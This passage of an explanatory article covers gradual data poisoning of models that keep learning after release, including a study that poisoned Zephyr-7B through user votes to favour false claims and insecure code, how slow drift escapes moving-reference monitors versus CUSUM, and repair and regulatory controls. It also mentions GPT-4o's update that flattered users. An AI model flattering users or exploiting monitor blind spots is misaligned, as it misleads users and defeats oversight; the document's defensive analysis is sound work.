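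Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them from the attacker. One target was a made-up animal called a "wag". Before training, the model chose the false claim about it over the true one in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had added the question "What is a wag?" to the prompts. The test questions didn't mention a random choice, so the change would have affected other users too.

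Votes for false financial news raised the share of false choices from 34% to 80.7%. The researchers also promoted code that skips a standard security check when connecting to a website, and after training, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of these experiments, so an operator relying on that test would have missed the problem.

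The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. About 100 were enough for a clear effect on the financial news, and the model still chose the false answer 73% of the time when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. Ordinary votes on recipes or emails do little to correct a false claim about the stock market. Moving-centre detectors differ because every honest point pulls the same centre back, so a small share of poisoned data can shift it only slightly.

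The model also learned something narrower than these percentages suggest. Choosing a false statement from two options is much easier than producing it in answer to an open question. When the researchers asked about the wag or the news without offering options, the model went back to its original answers, even when 40% of 5,000 votes were poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to promote, probably because the model could already write it.

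The training method also made a difference. The main results come from KTO, which learns from single votes. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the figures for the wag were only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but DPO's 11% is far below KTO's 51%.

The setup is realistic in that the attacker has only an ordinary user's powers, but the researchers assembled the votes themselves and never submitted any to a live service. Every malicious vote reached the training data, whereas a company might limit the weight of each account's votes or discard votes on strange prompts. The model also learned from all the votes in one training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could build up the same effect over months, as old votes drop out of the data and new ones arrive.

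### Products that learn within hours or days

Users' votes have changed at least one major product for everyone, though not through an attack. Hillel and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to the signals used in training, and later said that the votes had probably contributed to the flattery. It withdrew the update within days.

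Some update loops are much faster. In September 2025, the coding company Cursor said it trained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted or rejected suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next one took up to two hours. An attacker could adjust to each new version the same day, and the operator would have little time to inspect it.

Speed doesn't necessarily make such a product easy to poison. Cursor's model handled more than 400 million requests a day, so one person's choices would normally make up a tiny fraction of the data. But Hillel and colleagues' results suggest that a small fraction can be enough if few other users work on the same subject, such as a rarely used programming library. A useful filter would therefore limit each account's influence on each subject as well as on the training data as a whole.

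### Gmail, malware samples and Tay

Gmail users can correct the spam filter's mistakes. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammer groups had tried to skew the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Each was a burst of reports, although the campaign lasted months. He didn't say that the attempts had changed the filter's weights.

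Makers of antivirus software face a similar risk because they train detectors on samples that strangers supply. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* points out that online collections and decoy machines gather malware for training, which gives attackers a chance to add poisoned examples. Detectors also have to keep up with new malware. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) study attacks on the tools that alert operators when malware has changed.

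MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI includes a real case from 2020, in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had used a program to generate many variants of a single sample and uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Some of the variants may not have run, but security products still assigned them to that family. This was another flood of misleading samples into a collection that many companies use, but the published account doesn't establish that any company's model learned from them.

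Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay is the most famous example and one of the least clear. Microsoft released it on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness in the bot, and NIST treats the incident as poisoning through updates after release. However, some of the worst messages came from a feature that made Tay repeat whatever a user told it to say, which requires no learning. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show whether Tay's weights changed. Even if they did, the attack was too sudden to be an example of gradual poisoning.

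None of these cases is a confirmed example of gradual poisoning. The experiments show that such attacks can work under favourable conditions, but not how often anyone tries them.

### Why slow attacks may go unreported

A successful slow attack sets off very few alarms, because its inputs have to pass the filter to have any effect. If the model gets worse, the operator may blame ordinary drift and retrain it. Retraining can remove the evidence, or repeat the damage if the bad records are still in the training data. The old model versions and raw data needed to investigate may also be gone by the time anyone suspects an attack.

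The victim's own statistics can also hide the attack. In Paladini and colleagues' simulation, the bank recorded each undetected fraud as a legitimate payment, so its measured error rate would have been lower than the true rate. It would have learned of a fraud only if the customer complained. A company that finds the cause may prefer not to publish it, partly because the details could help the next attacker.

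Slow attacks may also be rare because criminals often have easier options. Someone who controls a customer's bank account can steal money today, and may lose access if they first spend weeks training the fraud detector. Gradual poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who has long-term access and whose goal the detector would otherwise block, such as a state-backed group inside an industrial plant. These attackers are also among the least likely to be noticed or to have their methods made public.

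## Detecting and undoing slow changes compared with sudden ones

A one-off attack and gradual poisoning can both get a fraudulent €900 payment past the bank's fraud model, but they need different checks and repairs. A checksum of the weights can reveal an overwritten file but not gradual poisoning, because every legitimate update also changes the checksum.

| | One-off attack | Gradual poisoning |
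|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A stolen credential, write access to a file or setting, or a program on the right machine | Often just an ordinary account, but the model must learn from what that account supplies |
| Visibility | One large difference between before and after | Many small differences, which add up only against a reference that stays still |
| Time to effect | Immediate, or whenever a trigger appears | Hours to months, depending on the update loop |
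| Evidence left | An altered file or a log entry, but often nothing after a restart if the change was only in working memory | Bad records among the training data, if the operator has kept them |
| Cost to the attacker | One break-in, or skill with hardware | Many acceptable inputs, possibly many accounts, and long-term access |
| Repair | Restore the approved file or reload the model | Find a clean earlier version and retrain without the bad records |

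Gradual poisoning usually requires less access but more persistence. An intruder who overwrites the blocking threshold needs to break in only once, while a poisoner has to keep sending inputs.

Poisoned records can also last longer than other evidence, because they stay in the training data until somebody deletes them. But they are hard to recognise, since the model accepted each one as normal.

### One slow change and three monitors

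Suppose the bank tracks the fraud model's average score each day. An attack that begins on day 1 lowers the average by a further 0.05 standard deviations each day, where one standard deviation is the usual size of its day-to-day variation. Without random noise, the total shift on day t is 0.05 × t standard deviations.

One monitor compares each day's score with the average of the previous seven days and raises an alarm if they differ by 3. Those seven days are on average four days old, so with a drift of 0.05 a day, the difference after the first week is always 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. The monitor never raises an alarm, however far the score moves in total, because its reference follows the data, like the centre in the moving-centre example.

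A second monitor, also with a limit of 3, compares each day with a fixed reference from before the attack. It raises an alarm on day 60.

The bank could also use a cumulative-sum monitor, or CUSUM, which adds up small shifts from the fixed reference:

new sum = max(0, old sum + today's shift − 0.5)

The 0.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation, and the alarm goes off when the sum reaches 5.

| Day | Difference from previous seven days | Shift from fixed reference | Cumulative sum |
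|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| 23 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 4.55 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.25 (alarm) |
| 60 | 0.2 | 3.0 (alarm) | Over the limit since day 24 |

*SafeDream* (2026) uses the same method, CUSUM, to detect attempts to wear down a chatbot's safety rules over several messages. Each message gives only a weak, noisy signal, but a real attack keeps pushing in one direction. *SafeDream* notes that CUSUM provably detects a change with the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. That proof assumes a sudden, lasting change, so it doesn't strictly cover a slow one.

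A sudden shift of 4 sets off both daily comparisons at once, and the cumulative sum passes its limit a day later. By the third day, the seven-day average includes two of the new values, so the difference between it and the latest value falls to about 2.9 and that alarm stops, although the model is still wrong. An operator who missed the first two days might think the problem had gone away.

Going more slowly doesn't help the attacker much against CUSUM. At 0.01 a day, the alarm goes off on day 82, when the total shift is only 0.82, compared with 1.2 for the faster attack. But an attacker who stops at 0.5 never sets it off. The bank therefore has to choose an allowance small enough that a shift equal to it does little harm.

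An operator can also run this kind of monitor on new training data before the model learns from it. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) evaluates such a check for models that predict the results of actions. A clean reference model predicts the result of each action in the new data, and the monitor adds up the prediction errors.

### Honest drift raises the same alarm

If rising prices lowered the average score by 0.05 a day, the monitors would react on the same days. Random noise causes false alarms too. A cumulative sum with these settings gives a false alarm about once every two and a half years if the noise is normally distributed and independent from one day to the next, but real data rarely meets these conditions.

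*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured this problem on real chat traffic. Its monitor looked for groups of accounts working together to copy a hosted model by collecting its answers. The monitor had to learn what normal traffic looked like, so an attacker could mislead it, even though nobody was poisoning a model.

Thresholds set once on early weeks gave false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against an intended 1%. Updating the thresholds from recent weeks cut one detector's false alarm rate to 0.7%, but let a patient attacker shift them. Every detector caught far fewer campaigns when they grew slowly through the weeks used to set the thresholds, and two detectors caught almost none.

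Khilar also proved a limit that applies to any test of this kind. Suppose honest users produce the same pattern as the attack in a fraction π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks. Then

chance of catching the attack in a given week ≤ α / π

If α is 1% and π is 20%, the chance is at most 5%, however the monitor is designed. To do better, the operator needs information that differs between honest users and attackers. For example, the bank could phone some of the customers whose payments caused the drift and ask whether they made them.

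If the attack differs even slightly from honest behaviour, detection is possible but may be slow. For a persistent attack and independent weeks, the best possible test needs on average about

weeks = ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much the weekly scores differ with and without the attack. With α at 1%, detection takes about nine weeks if D is 0.5 and about 92 weeks if D is 0.05.

### Separating false drift from real drift

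Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that responds to real changes and ignores false ones. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. The detector works in batches of 25 to 100 records:

1. Reconstruct the records in a new batch and calculate the average error.
2. Work out how this error has been changing over recent batches.
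3. Test whether the earlier trend helps predict the new one. If it doesn't, report a drift.
4. Train the network on the batch, giving suspicious records less influence.

The last step has two protections. One scales down the effect of extreme errors, and the other models noise and switches off inputs that look corrupted.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five established ones on 12 data streams, each with at least a million records. In one experiment, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a wrong label. In another, they inserted 10 to 100 blocks of 250 false records, each forming a consistent pattern. Their detector came first on every stream in both experiments. The detector's scaling down of extreme errors helped more against wrong labels, and its noise model helped more against false patterns.

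The size of the advantage is hard to judge. The paper defines its main measure as a loss of performance, so lower values should be better, but its tables treat higher values as better. It also doesn't test poisoning that advances gradually. Its method assumes that false data is a small and perhaps periodic part of the stream, while real drift becomes steadily more common. An attacker who imitates steady drift would break that assumption.

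Alarms from ordinary drift detectors may be a poor sign of poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, counted a standard detector's alarms on network traffic data. With one classifier, the detector raised 13 alarms both when all the labels were correct and when 40% were wrong. With another, the same change raised the count from 0 to 15. The study deserves little weight because its other results are erratic. For example, one classifier with a defence against poisoning did far better when every original training label was wrong than when none was.

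Attackers can also target the drift detector itself, as in the malware attacks that Yang and colleagues study. Some malware classifiers retrain on the samples that a detector flags as unfamiliar, so an attacker who can influence which samples it flags has some influence over what the classifier learns next.

### Changes that detectors missed or caught too late

*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, March 2026) examined how slow a change must be to escape detection. Hong made the speed readings of four simulated robots drift by adding artificial errors after the robots had finished learning. This drift was not an attack. A separate model predicted each robot's next readings, and three types of detector checked for unusual prediction errors.

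When the artificial error grew steadily, the detectors went from almost never catching it to almost always catching it over a narrow range of drift speeds. Below that range, they treated the drift as normal variation. A larger prediction model barely changed the range, but stricter alarm settings could shift it to speeds about ten times higher.

When the error rose and fell in a regular cycle, no detector noticed it at any strength. Hong attributes this to the highs and lows cancelling out. However, the cyclic error was also smaller. At the same setting, the steady error could grow for 700 steps and reach 700 times the cyclic error's peak. A poisoner would probably also have little use for a cycle around zero, because they want to move a model and keep it there.

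One robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one drift speed it fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. The robot was already unstable and fell about half the time with almost no drift. But any monitor that accumulates evidence can raise an alarm too late. For example, an alarm on day 24 is too late if a poisoned fraud model can do serious damage within ten days.

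Hong also tried CUSUM, which raised an alarm more than 95% of the time when there was no drift, because the prediction errors were never stable. The bank should therefore test its monitor on months of its own past data before relying on the alarm.

### Going back to a clean model

An operator can usually repair a flipped bit in memory by reloading the weights from disk. If a model has learned from poisoned data, the weights saved afterward are poisoned too. The operator then needs a clean earlier version and a record of the data the model has learned from since, and must decide how to handle what it learned from legitimate data.

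To choose a version to restore, the operator has to estimate when the attack began. In the monitoring example, an estimate based on the cumulative sum would be too late, because the sum was last at zero on day 10, when the model already had a shift of 0.5. A bank that relied only on the fixed reference would discover the problem on day 60. If it had kept only its last three fortnightly versions, from days 28, 42 and 56, all three would be poisoned.

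The data record should show who supplied each training example and when, who or what labelled it, and which versions of the model learned from it. NIST recommends tracking where a dataset came from and protecting it against later changes. It also describes poison forensics, which traces a successful attack back to the training records responsible. The bank might use this technique to trace one large fraud that the model approved back to the smaller payments that had trained the model to approve it.

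The bank could then return to the old version. This would remove the poison, but also what the model had learned from two months of real changes in spending, so it would block more legitimate payments. The bank could instead retrain the old version on all later records except the suspect ones. That would keep most of what the model had learned from genuine records, but put back any poison the investigators had missed. Leaving out every payment from the affected accounts would be safer, but would also discard some genuine data.

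While it retrains the model, the bank would probably use the old version and have staff review the payments it blocks. Keeping the poisoned model and waiting for honest data to correct it makes sense only if the shift is small and the attack has stopped.

The operator also has to clean up everything else the bad data affected, such as a replay buffer or the monitor's thresholds. Otherwise, the repaired model may learn from the poisoned data again, or the monitor may treat the next attack as normal.

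### Controls on the update loop

Limiting how much training data each user can supply forces an attacker to obtain more accounts. If no account can supply more than 0.1% of the data, an attacker who needs a 5% share must control at least 50 accounts. This would stop many lone fraudsters, but organised groups can obtain far more. Khilar cites Anthropic's report of a campaign to copy its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

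Examining accounts one at a time caught almost none of Khilar's simulated campaigns. Looking for accounts that behaved alike caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, but in those tests the attacker held 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When the attacker held 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low.

Delaying updates gives customers time to correct the data. If the bank waits 60 days before training on a payment, customers will probably have reported many of the frauds that the model recorded as legitimate. The delay addresses the false labels in Paladini and colleagues' simulation. However, the model will always be two months behind real changes, and waiting doesn't help with records that nobody is likely to correct, such as votes on an obscure subject.

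Robust averaging reduces the influence of extreme values. Suppose ten phones send updates to a shared model. Nine send 0.1, and an attacker's phone sends 10. The ordinary average is 1.09, but the median, or middle value, is still 0.1. According to NIST, Rubinstein and colleagues protected their network monitor in a similar way, by replacing variance with a measure based on medians. But if the attacker's phone sends 0.12 each time, it looks much like the others. NIST warns that determined attackers can design updates that get past rules for excluding bad ones.

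Another option is to split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and take the majority vote. One bad record can then change at most one vote. If 50 models vote 40 to 10, the attacker needs bad records in at least 15 of the parts to force a tie. This holds even if the records look normal. But 15 records may not be many for a patient attacker, and each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which will probably make it less accurate.

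A fixed test set is good at revealing general damage. NIST says that attacks that degrade a whole model usually show up in standard performance figures, whereas attacks on a few chosen inputs are notoriously hard to defend against. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, for example, poisoning barely changed scores on a general knowledge test. The bank's test set should therefore include confirmed frauds of the kinds it most needs to block. As fraud changes, the bank should add new cases and keep the old ones, because replacing them would leave it without a fixed reference.

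A similar check measures how each training example affects the model's accuracy and discards any that lower it. It would probably miss the early stage of an attack like the one in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, where the altered data hardly affects accuracy until the final update.

Staged release, which gives a new version to a few users before everyone else, limits the harm from a sudden failure, including one at the end of a quiet phase. It is less useful against steady poisoning if the operator compares each version only with the one before. In the monitoring example, consecutive fortnightly versions differ by 0.7, well below the limit of 3, but the fifth release differs from the day 0 version by 3.5. The operator should therefore keep the day 0 version and also run it on the same inputs, even if it no longer serves customers.

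For the bank, delayed updates and a test set of confirmed frauds are probably the best place to start. Both use information that arrives after the payment and that the fraudster can't easily control.

### Article 15 and NIST's taxonomy

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in service to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that such loops can change a model's data even without an attacker.

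Another paragraph of Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning and model poisoning. In a high-risk system, an attack like the one Paladini and colleagues simulated would probably fall under both paragraphs, because the criminal exploits a feedback loop. It's less clear whether someone who casts false votes from an ordinary account counts as an unauthorised third party.

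Article 15 sets no numerical limits and doesn't require any of the update controls. It does list backup plans as one way to make a system robust, and such a plan could include a clean earlier version.

These requirements don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law passed in July, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The amending law cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

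The law covers high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It doesn't specify whether routine retraining could count as a significant change. The bank's fraud model would probably not be covered in any case, because Annex III's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

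NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is voluntary guidance, so it has no application date. It cites Tay, the attacks on Gmail's filter and the VirusTotal case as evidence of the risks of online learning. Its advice on poisoning includes cleaning the training data, using training methods that tolerate bad records, and controlling access to the data. NIST cautions that data cleaning works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the poisoning is stealthy. It also notes that many defences have worked in tests but have no proof of security, so new attacks may defeat them.
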